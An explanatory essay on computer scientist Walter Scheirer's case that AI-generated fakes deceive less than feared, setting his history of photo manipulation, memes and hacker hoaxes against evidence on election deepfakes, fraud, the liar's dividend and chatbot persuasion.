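# Walter Scheirer's case against alarm over generative AI

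## Who is Walter Scheirer, and what alarm is he answering?

Walter J. Scheirer is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. He works in media forensics, the study of whether and how someone has altered an image, video or recording. He also writes history and cultural criticism about the internet. Since 2021 he has argued that fakes made with artificial intelligence (AI) deceive people far less than experts predicted. He thinks most of them continue an old habit of telling stories.

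The fear Scheirer is answering began in 2017, when the first deepfakes appeared online. Forecasters soon expected convincing fake videos to swing elections and set off violence, and some compared deepfakes to nuclear weapons.

### The basic terms

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing data. Most of these systems are artificial neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers little by little until the network captures the patterns in a mass of examples, many from the public internet. The network can then produce new material of the same kind. In *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, Scheirer dates the turning point to 2012, when researchers showed how well large networks performed on graphics chips, which are sold mostly to gamers. His two examples of generative models are GPT-3,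 an OpenAI language model that writes comprehensible passages of text, and the deepfake algorithm, which reanimates recorded video of a person.

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person or event that someone has made or altered with generative AI. Some experts define the word more broadly. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, included synthetic text in his definition when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee.

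A cheapfake can be made without AI, for example by slowing a video down or putting a false caption on a real photograph. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, a viral video appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a wire on the debate stage. Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021) note in *Meme Warfare* that the "wire" was a crease in his shirt.

Misinformation is false content, and disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Much of Scheirer's disagreement with other experts is about how much content counts as either. For example, a joke picture of a president playing a video game is false, but nobody mistakes it for news.

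### From hacker channels to media forensics

Scheirer's first computer was a Texas Instruments machine that plugged into the family television. In middle school he began spending time in hacker channels on Internet Relay Chat, an early system of online chat rooms, he told Nautilus in *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023). He was drawn in by "textfiles", plain-text magazines that hackers wrote for one another, which mixed working instructions for the Unix operating system with conspiracy stories and UFO tales that could not possibly be true. He liked the blend, and it gave him an early picture of the internet as a place where people made things up for each other's pleasure. His later work relies heavily on that picture.

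His University of Notre Dame faculty page, *Walter Scheirer*, lists a first degree in computer science and international relations from Lehigh University (2004), a master's from Lehigh (2006) and a doctorate in engineering from the University of Colorado (2009). In *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer*, a profile for Notre Dame's magazine, Beasley writes that Scheirer came to computing by accident, through a laboratory job he took for extra money. He then helped found a startup and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard's Center for Brain Science before joining Notre Dame in 2015.

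Much of Scheirer's technical research concerns recognition by machines, including open set recognition, the problem of getting a system to detect that an object belongs to none of the categories it was trained on. AI and Faith, a group he has advised since January 2025, says in its profile *Walter J. Scheirer* that he chairs the technical community on pattern analysis and machine intelligence at the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, and sits on the board of the Computer Vision Foundation. He is therefore an established member of the field that produced deepfakes. Forensic expertise can establish that somebody altered a picture, but whether anybody believed it is a question for social scientists, which Scheirer argues mostly as a historian and an observer.

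Scheirer was not always a sceptic. Before the 2020 US election, he was building an AI system to give early warning of disinformation with Tim Weninger, a Notre Dame computer scientist, and Michael Yankoski, a doctoral candidate in theology and peace studies. The team gathered more than two million images and other items from Twitter and Instagram about Indonesia's 2019 general election, whose result set off protests in which eight people died. In the University of Notre Dame's *Early warning system being built to fight disinformation online*, Scheirer said that "the disinformation age is here". He asked readers to imagine a video that attributed false words to one world leader to set him against another.

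The material the team had found in Indonesia was cruder than that. It included manipulated images with false claims attached, fabricated stories under the logos of real news outlets, and memes (pictures, often with captions, that people copy, alter and pass on) meant to provoke. The Kroc Institute's *A new AI early warning system to combat disinformation and prevent violence* mentions fake stories bearing the CNN logo, and memes from the winning side that portrayed the opposition as prone to violence. Supporters of both candidates shared such material. The researchers plainly thought the danger was real, though finding this material around a violent election does not prove that it caused the violence.

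Scheirer's doubts grew out of the same line of work. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was paying his laboratory to find ways to detect manipulated media, and he noticed that many of the computer scientists around him treated anything manipulated as suspect. For them, he told Beasley, "'fake' meant bad". That did not match the internet he had grown up on. In the Institute for Social Concerns' *Fake or fiction?* (2024), a profile from another Notre Dame centre, he describes the message from his research community as "the sky is falling" and admits that he "sort of believed it in the beginning". But in the years that followed, he never came across a perfect fake image that had led to a crisis.

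Scheirer wrote the book that came out of those doubts during a fellowship at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in 2020 and 2021. The institute's page *Walter J. Scheirer* lists his project there as a study of visual media and trust.

 The institute's common theme that year was the nature of trust, and the other fellows worked in politics, technology and the arts.

Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on how a society should be organised, is the other source of his thinking. He told the Institute for Social Concerns that it suits questions about technology because it began as a response to the Industrial Revolution. The Nautilus interviewer had trouble reconciling this with the anarchic hacker. Scheirer answered that both are about community, since the hackers were strangers who built something lasting together and the Church's teaching is concerned with how people flourish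 together.

### What he has written

His main texts on technology and society are these, in rough order:

- "An AI Early Warning System to Monitor Online Disinformation, Stop Violence, and Protect Elections" (2020), with Weninger and Yankoski. It appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that keeps the Doomsday Clock, and presents the monitoring system and the Indonesian case.
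- *Meme Warfare* (May 2021), in the same magazine. Yankoski and colleagues argue that defences against disinformation should look for popular fakes rather than perfect ones.
- *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (Stanford University Press, December 2023). Scheirer follows four communities (hackers, digital artists, forensics specialists and AI researchers) and starts from the invention of the camera.
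- Interviews around the book, chiefly with Nautilus in December 2023 and the Institute for Social Concerns in February 2024. They hold his bluntest statements on deepfakes.
- "Alt Text" (May 2024), an essay on hacker textfiles and the production of conspiracy theories online, which Bunk's *Walter J. Scheirer* lists.
- *Virtue in Virtual Spaces* (Liturgical Press, 2024), with Louisa Conwill and Megan Levis. The three apply themes of Catholic social teaching to the design and use of technology.
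- A short contribution to a round table by Brooks, Craven and colleagues (2025), in *What should open source AI mean?*, on who should control AI models.
- A paper by Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2025), in *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, which they revised in February 2026.

The last two items show that Scheirer's attention has turned since the book to power over AI. Subsidiarity is the principle that the most local community able to make its own decisions should control a system. In the round table, Scheirer applies it to the debate over what counts as "open source" AI, and deception hardly enters into his argument. A campaign group that wants its own chatbot can adapt a model if a company has published the finished parameters, even if the company keeps the training data secret. University researchers who want to know exactly how the model works need the training data as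 well. Scheirer considers both cases open source in some sense, and thinks the community's needs decide how much openness is enough.

Scheirer is concerned about some uses of AI. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Walter Scheirer* page includes an article he wrote with three colleagues disputing the claim that software can identify criminals from photographs of their faces. The page's summary calls work on such software "very dangerous". He also still helps identify fakes. In April 2024, according to Notre Dame News, he told *USA Today* that a circulating picture was probably AI-generated, citing its badly rendered fingers.

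### The alarm

Predictions of disaster quickly followed the first deepfakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Threat of Deep Fakes* reported that some experts feared deepfakes could "spark violence, war, or genocide". In 2020 Tim Hwang and Clint Watts published an article headlined "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy", which Scheirer and his co-authors singled out the following year as a failed forecast. Scheirer had given his own warning about world leaders during the 2020 election season.

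The comparison with nuclear weapons comes from a 2017 report by Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie for the Pew Research Center, an American think tank. According to the passage Scheirer quotes near the start of his book, the public can grasp what nuclear weapons destroy but will never understand "the utterly corrosive power of the internet to civilized society". He complains that this likens the internet to a weapon of mass destruction "merely because it is a participatory space". That is a little unfair, because the passage gives a different reason, which is that people have no reliable way of telling what is true from what is false. The passage is also about the internet as a whole, and deepfakes had barely appeared when Pew published it. Scheirer is therefore answering two fears, an older one about a medium in which anybody can publish anything and a newer one about machines that make the forgeries.

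Herbert Lin, a cyber security specialist, has taken the fear furthest. GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* describes an article in which Lin called information warfare conducted through computer networks "an existential threat in its own right", alongside nuclear weapons and climate change. In March 2026, he set out three scenarios in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which AI helps push a crisis towards nuclear war by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear powers send one another. The scenarios are hypothetical and include no estimate of their likelihood.

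Others had doubted the forecasts before Scheirer. In May 2020 the NPR story *Why Fake Video, Audio May Not Be As Powerful In Spreading Disinformation* (WVTF) reported that sophisticated fakes had not become the factor people once feared, and two specialists thought deepfakes might have missed their moment. The Russia specialist Keir Giles called them the "dog that never barked", reasoning that the public had heard too much about deepfakes to be shocked by them. Hwang was also among the doubters that year, and he expected detection to improve as deepfakes multiplied. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes: Think Again* disputed such views.

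The alarm has continued since the book was published. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. Scheirer could easily accept a number like that. In his first chapter, he already argues that nearly all the images and videos on social media have been altered in some way, if only by a phone camera that makes its owner look better. He and Farid can agree that fakes are everywhere and still disagree about how they affect people.

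### Whose phrase is "moral panic"?

A moral panic is public alarm about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence for it. The term fits a familiar account of how people react to new media. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, quotes an 1858 attack on the telegraph as "too fast for the truth" and recalls a 1938 radio play that convinced some listeners Martians were invading. Beasley finds the same pattern in Scheirer's book, with alarm over Photoshop in the 1990s and over the metaverse, a proposed shared virtual world, in 2021.

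Scheirer uses the phrase "moral panic" more narrowly. In his first chapter it describes the reaction to *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's 1729 pamphlet suggesting that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Swift was attacking the neglect of the poor, but generations of readers have missed the joke and taken offence. When Scheirer turns to the internet, he says that people usually discuss online falsehood "in alarmist terms", and he promises to avoid alarmism. The closest he comes to describing a panic over AI is a passing reference to "panic about deepfake". He does not call the fear of AI a moral panic in that chapter, or in his interviews with Nautilus, Beasley and the Institute for Social Concerns.

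Some coverage of Scheirer's work uses stronger words than he does. Stanford University Press' *Links for A History of Fake Things on the Internet* lists a *New Yorker* article headed "What the Doomsayers Get Wrong about Deep Fakes". "Doomsayers" now usually suggests people who expect AI to end humanity, but the article was about doctored videos.

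## Why does he think AI fakes deceive less than feared?

Scheirer first argues that people have altered photographs since the nineteenth century and usually expected viewers to notice. He says the political fakes that work today are crude and popular, and that most videos altered with AI are jokes. He also says that by the end of 2023, six years after the first deepfakes, none had changed an election or led to political violence. He has a different kind of evidence for each claim, and some of it is much better than the rest.

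### Altered photographs before AI

Early cameras left either the sky washed out or the ground hard to see in landscapes, so photographers added clouds by hand or joined the sky from one negative to the land from another, as the curator Mia Fineman explains in a book that Bunk discusses. Mathew Brady, who photographed the American Civil War, added an officer to a portrait of General Sherman. A picture of General Grant at City Point, Virginia, combines three photographs, according to *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (DJangi, 2024). Spirit photographers exposed the same film twice, so that a dead relative seemed to hover beside the sitter. Scheirer told Nautilus that people who make deepfakes of the dead are doing essentially the same thing.

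In his chapter on Photoshop, Scheirer concludes that the aims of photo manipulation have hardly changed since the camera appeared, and that the people who altered photos "more often than not" meant the observer to understand that something had changed. He bases this on surviving examples, which lean towards obvious fakes because they exclude forgeries that nobody ever detected. Some of the known cases don't fit his conclusion either. Nobody looking at Brady's portrait could have picked out the added officer, and the New York Evening Graphic was notorious in the 1920s and 1930s for passing off composite photographs as genuine, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*. The history is good evidence that fakes are nothing new, but much weaker evidence that they fooled few people.

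Farid thinks the comparison fails anyway. Smithsonian Magazine reports his remark that today's deepfakes are "wildly different" from the old manipulations, because the technology can do more and far more people can use it. The philosopher Regina Rini has a related worry. According to Cardiff University's summary, she argues that video discourages people from lying because they know a recording might turn up. If anyone can fake a recording, it is only as trustworthy as the person who offers it. People kept trusting photographs despite their long record of manipulation, which partly answers this worry, but making a convincing composite used to require a darkroom and training.

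Scheirer also has an explanation for his colleagues' alarm. He argues that media forensics specialists themselves invented most of the algorithms that hide evidence of tampering, and that they often relied on mythmaking when they warned the public about altered images. He may be right about their motives, but a danger they exaggerated could still turn out to be real.

### Crude fakes and political memes

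In 2021 Yankoski and colleagues wrote that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 presidential election or shaped any major world event, and that cruder manipulations could be "far more effective and influential". Their example was the video of Biden's supposed wire. The video shows that a crude fake can spread widely, but showing that crude fakes work better than sophisticated ones would require comparing the two.

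People who study propaganda give a reason to expect AI fakes to deceive less than feared. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024), Carl Miller of the think tank Demos says that influence operations rarely try to change minds with convincing false pictures. They agree with people, flatter them and confirm their grievances, and a picture that does this need not look real. The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, also argues that deepfakes are not worth the expense to propagandists. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia apparently staged a bombing with corpses in a car, which investigators needed a week to disprove, whereas a deepfake of President Zelensky the following month was exposed within minutes.

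The economic argument is now out of date. It assumed that making a fake required thousands of dollars of processors, skilled engineers and weeks of training. But PolitiFact reports that in January 2024 a New Orleans street magician cloned Biden's voice in 20 minutes for $1. Miller's argument does not depend on what a fake costs.

Scheirer and his co-authors were still worried about disinformation in 2021, but their worry had moved from deepfakes to memes. Yankoski and colleagues complained that social media platforms were looking for disinformation mainly in text, although much of what people post is pictures, video, audio and memes. They said that catching disinformation in these forms would require entirely new AI systems. In February 2021, Scheirer and Yankoski discussed their meme project on the Kroc Institute's podcast episode *AI, Social Media, and Mass Violence Prevention*, which described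 manipulated political memes as a contributor to instability.

*Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (Theisen, Brogan and colleagues, 2020) describes in full the Indonesian study, which is the technical work behind the project. Indonesian fact-checkers helped the team choose which hashtags and accounts to collect from. The team's software breaks each image into small patches and looks for other images that share some of them, such as a logo or a hand gesture. It then treats the matches as links in a network and sorts the network into 7,691 clusters. To check that the clusters made sense, the researchers showed 1,838 online workers sets of five images, four from one cluster and one that didn't belong. The workers picked out the image that didn't belong 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

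Much of what turned up was harmless. Nearly a tenth of the images belonged to clusters of people showing an ink-stained finger to prove they had voted. More than a fifth were advertisements, including many for a pill that promised to make adults taller. Regional police forces had posted warnings about fake news. But one cluster held photographs of tally sheets that supporters of the losing candidate, Prabowo Subianto, offered as proof of fraud. Theisen and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had altered the photographs. They assumed from the size of the protests that many Indonesians found them credible. This inference is weak because people who already thought the election was stolen would have marched without seeing a tally sheet. The study shows that software can find political memes in bulk, but the researchers did not test whether the memes predicted violence, as an early warning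 system would require.

### "Memes all the way down"

Scheirer's best-known evidence is a class exercise. He sent his students to search the internet for AI-doctored videos, and he told Nautilus that they found "memes all the way down". The magazine's examples of convincing deepfakes include a fake Tom Cruise talking about hand-washing and Nicolas Cage inserted into films he never made.

This is thin evidence. Scheirer doesn't say how many students or videos were involved, or what counted as a meme. The method also favours his conclusion, because students searching the open internet will find fakes that are popular and obvious. They will miss deepfakes that pass for ordinary videos, and a deepfake that a criminal uses on a single victim never becomes public. Giorgio Patrini, then head of the deepfake-detection company Sensity, looked at a different set of deepfakes and told Smithsonian Magazine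 that "the majority of deepfakes created by experts are malicious". His statement is compatible with Scheirer's, since many malicious fakes humiliate people without deceiving anyone.

A finding that AI fakes are mostly memes is reassuring only if memes are mostly harmless. Scheirer's earlier work is in some tension with that assumption, because two years before, he had been building software on the premise that some memes help to start riots.

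The same interview opens with a fake that did deceive people. In May 2023, a false image of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated online and briefly alarmed investors on Wall Street. Nautilus calls it the first major case of a viral AI-generated image moving the market. Alarmists can cite it because it fooled people with money at stake, and sceptics because it did not hold up to scrutiny. People had to believe the image only long enough to trade on it, whereas elections usually allow more time for a correction.

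### The record up to 2024

In December 2023, Scheirer said of fears about elections and violence that "none of that has transpired". A single good counterexample would refute this claim, and the best candidate came from Slovakia. Two days before the country's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party came second. Nobody has established whether the recording lost the party votes, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because so much else happened during the campaign.

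The following year was a larger test, with elections in dozens of countries and much better tools. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections that the magazine Wired had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a voice clone to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor or voice actor could have produced similar content without AI for at most a few hundred dollars per case.

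That supports Scheirer better than his students' search does, though half is much less than "all the way down". Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts by fact-checkers in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the United States and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. Their explanation, which is close to Miller's, is that people look for claims that suit what they already believe, and a larger supply of false material competes for the attention of the same partisans.

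In the most notorious American case, robocalls used a clone of Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. Up to 20,000 people received one, according to Tech Policy Press, and the consultant behind the calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. It is unclear whether the calls kept anyone from voting. Tech Policy Press also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. The security specialist Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had little to do with the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

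Brookings, a Washington think tank, objects that this was a rush to judgement. It had warned earlier that the "sky is falling" story rested on very little evidence, and it thinks the verdict that misinformation "is not an AI problem" does too, because researchers have so little data. The objection is a good one, since Wired's list contains only the fakes that somebody noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the list may have many gaps, and they classified the fakes by what the makers intended, which doesn't directly measure what viewers believed. Their cost comparison also considers only one fake at a time, and a few hundred dollars per video, though trivial for one, is a serious obstacle to making ten thousand.

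A fake can also affect politics without changing anyone's vote, so counting only swung elections would understate the effect of fakes. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes in 2024 had been used "seemingly quite effectively" to stir partisan animus and entrench misleading impressions of candidates.

### Elections and war since then

In 2026 AI fakes became a normal part of American campaigning. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, on which campaigns had spent just under $80 million. In October, Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Campaigns ultimately spent $187 million on AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times what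 they spent on them in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

Some of these ads were sophisticated. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a hyper-real video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Such ads weaken the sceptics' case in one respect. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, but a campaign with an advertising budget has already paid for distribution. Spending on AI ads doesn't show that they persuade voters, though, since campaigns may like them simply because they are quick to make. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely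 to prefer ads made by people, although a viewer can dislike an ad and still believe it.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 produced both AI fakes meant to troll and AI fakes meant to deceive. Pro-Iranian groups used AI "to troll Trump and try to control the war narrative", according to the Associated Press, quoted in The Contrarian's *Why the Meme Wars are No Laughing Matter*. Scheirer would predict trolling, but a quieter Iranian operation fits his argument less well. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. They had used ChatGPT to write the stories and to invent the seven reporters named as their authors. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that, according to the Clemson University researcher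 Darren Linvill, the stories read well enough that legitimate outlets published some of them. AI therefore fooled editors, whose job is to check, with stories that a search for memes would have missed because they were neither funny nor spectacular.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published *Meme Warfare*, has since published writers who are more worried about fakes. In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) grants that trickery is ancient but says that the realism and volume of today's fakes are new. He cites an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that Russia risked a war with NATO in October 2022 by using deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the false story that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb". If she is right, fakes contributed to a dangerous crisis a year before Scheirer's interview. But the allegation came from a nuclear-armed government, so it would have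 drawn attention without any fakes.

None of these cases shows that a deepfake decided an election or started a war, so his 2023 claim has held up in its narrow form. The broader claim, that AI fakes seldom deceive, has held up less well.

### Fraud, and spotting fakes by eye

Deepfakes deceive most plainly in fraud. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A fraudster needs to convince one person for an hour, while someone spreading a political fake has to convince a large audience that includes opponents and journalists. Kapoor and Narayanan left scams out of their argument for this kind of reason, and they accept that more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing.

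People are also bad at spotting fakes by looking. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an overall accuracy of roughly 56%, barely better than chance. Most of the fakes in those experiments are now old and comparatively poor. Machines are not dependable either. According to Ahmed, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

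These results weaken Scheirer's argument less than they seem to. He argues that people usually know from the context what they are looking at, not that they can see the difference, and laboratory tests remove that context. But a competent fraudster also removes it and supplies a false one.

### Doubting what is real

A fake can do damage without fooling anybody if it makes people doubt genuine evidence. Liars can exploit that doubt, as when a politician caught on tape says the tape is AI, and this advantage is called the liar's dividend. Columbia Journalism Review, in an article otherwise dismissive of deepfakes, suggests it is perhaps the greatest risk, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it among AI's real dangers. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts expressing the same fear about the midterms.

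Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back support among people who had read about the scandal but did little among those who had seen video of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers ran the experiments before convincing fake video was widespread, and video evidence will withstand such denials only as long as people trust it more than text.

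Sceptics reply that alarm feeds the problem, because every warning that nobody can believe their eyes any more makes it more plausible when a liar calls real evidence fake. The New Atlantis raises a similar concern about elections, that Americans who keep hearing about foreign manipulation will come to see every result as suspect. This reply works against exaggerated warnings, but it is weaker once fakes are common, because doubt is then reasonable. *What happens when seeing is no longer believing?* (2025) adds that realistic fakes are arriving just as people increasingly choose to see only what they agree with, which is a danger because democratic debate needs shared facts.

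### Better tools, and persuasion without pictures

Farid's complaint about the old photographs applies to all of Scheirer's evidence. Six quiet years with clumsy, expensive tools are weak evidence of what cheap, excellent ones will do. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people have raised the same fear about each new tool. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, journalists predicted a flood of it when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and a 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. Their explanation is that demand limits misinformation, so better tools should not matter much. But the failed predictions are only as reassuring as this explanation, which assumes that AI competes for the attention of people who have already made up their minds.

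Chatbots, which can persuade people without fake images, cast doubt on that assumption. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters in three countries talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. In the United States, it moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for television advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded mainly by filling their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

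Scheirer's argument hardly addresses persuasion by chatbots. His history concerns pictures, and a voter who knows they are talking to a machine can still come away believing something false. The best reply is that the experimenters paid people to argue about politics with a chatbot, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to do it for free.

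## Why does he see generative AI as a creative medium?

Scheirer thinks people need myths, and that the internet and generative AI have given them a new way to make them. This is how he explains why people make so many online fakes, even if most of them are memes and jokes. He writes in the book that rulers have understandable reasons to control information, but he wants to know why almost everybody else fakes things too.

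### Myths, lies and bullshit

The theory comes from the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who noticed that the myths of very different societies resemble one another. He concluded that human minds produce myths unconsciously. A myth lets people think about a contradiction they cannot otherwise resolve by simplifying it. Lévi-Strauss considered this kind of thinking as rigorous as science, but applied to different things. Scheirer takes from him the idea that humanity lives on two timelines at once, a historical one of physical events and a fictional one called the myth cycle. Everybody in a community knows the characters and settings of its myth cycle, so anybody can rework them to comment on current events.

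Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that in the 1960s the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan foresaw a global network on which people would exchange projections of their imagination. In the 1990s, businesses instead promised that the internet would be an "information superhighway", which they expected to work more or less like a database. Scheirer thinks this promise causes most of the misunderstanding, because people who expect a database see anything invented as a fault.

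Scheirer then uses definitions from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to distinguish myths from lies and bullshit, which people often confuse with them. A lie is an attempt to deceive someone for a specific, limited purpose. Bullshit is mostly empty talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A myth has content, belongs to a whole community and builds connections between its members. Scheirer says memes are too creative to be lies and typically have no immediate objective. He also says they carry too much information to be bullshit.

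These definitions concern what a story is for, but a myth can still leave people with false beliefs, as Scheirer's own examples show. Many people, ancient and modern, have believed without definitive proof that the Trojan War happened. Herodotus reported that ants bigger than foxes dug up gold in the Persian desert, and Pliny the Elder repeated the story as fact hundreds of years later. Scheirer answers that Greek audiences expected historians to mix myth into their accounts, which may excuse Herodotus but hardly helps Pliny's readers. Scheirer also concludes that the situation is "ultimately good" if the urge to tell meaningful stories explains why there is so much fake material online, but he doesn't measure how much of the material it explains.

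### Painted pots, ghosts and AI art

Scheirer's favourite ancestor of the meme is the Greek pot. Athenian workshops made hundreds of thousands of vases in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, so ordinary households owned pictures of well-known stories. The painters used stock characters, much as meme makers do. One jug shows an owl dressed for war as the goddess Athena, and Scheirer prints beside it a picture of Doge, a Shiba Inu from internet memes, dressed as Darth Vader. Another shows a satyr in place of the hero Heracles, and he pairs it with Wojak, a melancholy cartoon figure, dressed as Captain America.

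The comparison works well for jokes of this kind, which are funny because the viewer knows the original. Nobody took the owl for a news report. The comparison works much less well for a fake presented as a record of a real event.

AI matters to this history because it removes the need for skill. A person once had to be an artist to retell a story in pictures, Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum, but creative software now lets anybody do it. In March 2025, on ThinkND's *The New AI, Part 7*, a Notre Dame podcast, he gave the example of a gallery of AI art he had organised the year before at one of the largest computer science conferences. Professional artists, amateurs and "random folks on the internet" sent in work, and many of them used AI to comment on AI. Scheirer said that AI was a new medium for these artists and was not displacing them. That is probably true of people who choose to enter an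 AI art show, but their experience doesn't show whether AI is displacing other artists.

His host, John Behrens, said that an art department tries to teach its students to hallucinate, whereas an engineer who invents an answer may bring down a bridge. A model's tendency to make things up can therefore be the reason to use it for art, even though it is a fault in engineering.

Scheirer told Nautilus that Victorian spirit photographs and AI replicas of the dead both come from an inclination to keep in touch with people who have died, and that McLuhan would probably be happy about the new version. This shared motive explains why people want such things, but it doesn't show whether they are good for them. Whether a spirit photograph was a keepsake or a fraud depended on whether the client knew about the double exposure. Chatbot replicas also differ from the photographs because they answer back,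 and so attribute to the dead person opinions and promises that he or she never expressed.

### The hackers who fooled Dateline

On 27 October 1992, the NBC programme Dateline broadcast a segment on computer hackers. According to the transcript in Computer underground Digest (1992), an electronic newsletter, a hacker called "Quintin", shown in silhouette with his voice altered, said he had broken into telephone companies, military installations and senators' computers. The reporter, Jon Scott, told viewers that Quintin had also browsed secret government files on UFOs, while the camera showed a screen of text about UFO information at an Air Force base in Ohio. The hackers really had broken into government and corporate systems but had made up the part about UFOs, according to Notre Dame's teaching note on NBC's *Dateline on Computer Hacking* (1992).

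In his chapter on the affair, *On the Virtual Frontier of the Imagination*, Scheirer treats it as a very early case of faking the news, in which the hackers fooled both the interviewers and the viewers. But Jim Thomas, one of the newsletter's editors, wrote within days that the UFO screen had "a piscine smell". He suspected that it showed a public file, or bait planted to trap intruders. Thomas was angrier with NBC. He thought the producers had settled on their story in advance, and he complained that they made routine commands, which anyone with internet access could type, look like break-ins.

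The story then grew. In February 1993 Computer underground Digest printed an account of hackers who had supposedly searched government networks for proof of a UFO cover-up, with help from sympathetic military officials. One of the hackers had reportedly not been heard from since finding data on a flying saucer in southern California. The accompanying file was titled "Project ALF-1", which recalls the alien in a television comedy of the time. The editors ran it as computer culture, "whether myth or reality". Omega, Fleming and White Knight, members of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, also described the broadcast in a text file in *Better, Stronger, Faster*, under the name "Project Green Cheese".

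Hackers could enjoy the hoax as satire of journalists who would broadcast anything, but it deceived NBC's viewers, who had reason to trust the programme. Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that the hacker Chris Goggans used such sensational, barely plausible fakes to promote his subculture. If Quintin had the same purpose, his file was a lie by Frankfurt's definition, because he was deceiving people for a limited end. It became a myth only when other hackers took it up and added to it. A story can evidently be first a lie and then a myth, so sorting fakes into these two categories won't separate the harmful ones from the harmless.

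This fake seems to have done little damage. But Scheirer agreed with his interviewer that QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, later used the same tactic of getting the mainstream media to amplify an extreme but superficially plausible message.

### When the out-group misses the joke

In the same interview Scheirer said that "a lot of what's perceived to be misinformation is really parody and satire", and that the out-group "just hasn't figured it out". This is a good warning against deleting jokes as disinformation. But it is a poor defence against the charge of misleading people, because an audience can believe a joke whatever the joker intended. A Dateline viewer who missed the joke, for example, came away with a false belief about the government.

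Hackers told stories partly to mislead outsiders. Scheirer describes this storytelling as a way to sort newcomers to the early internet, many of whom would misunderstand the stories, which the in-group found very funny.

Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, Scheirer's usual example of misunderstood satire, favours his case more than most examples would. Readers who miss its irony misjudge what Swift wanted and get angry with him, whereas someone who misses the irony in a fake news report is misled about the news itself and may act on it.

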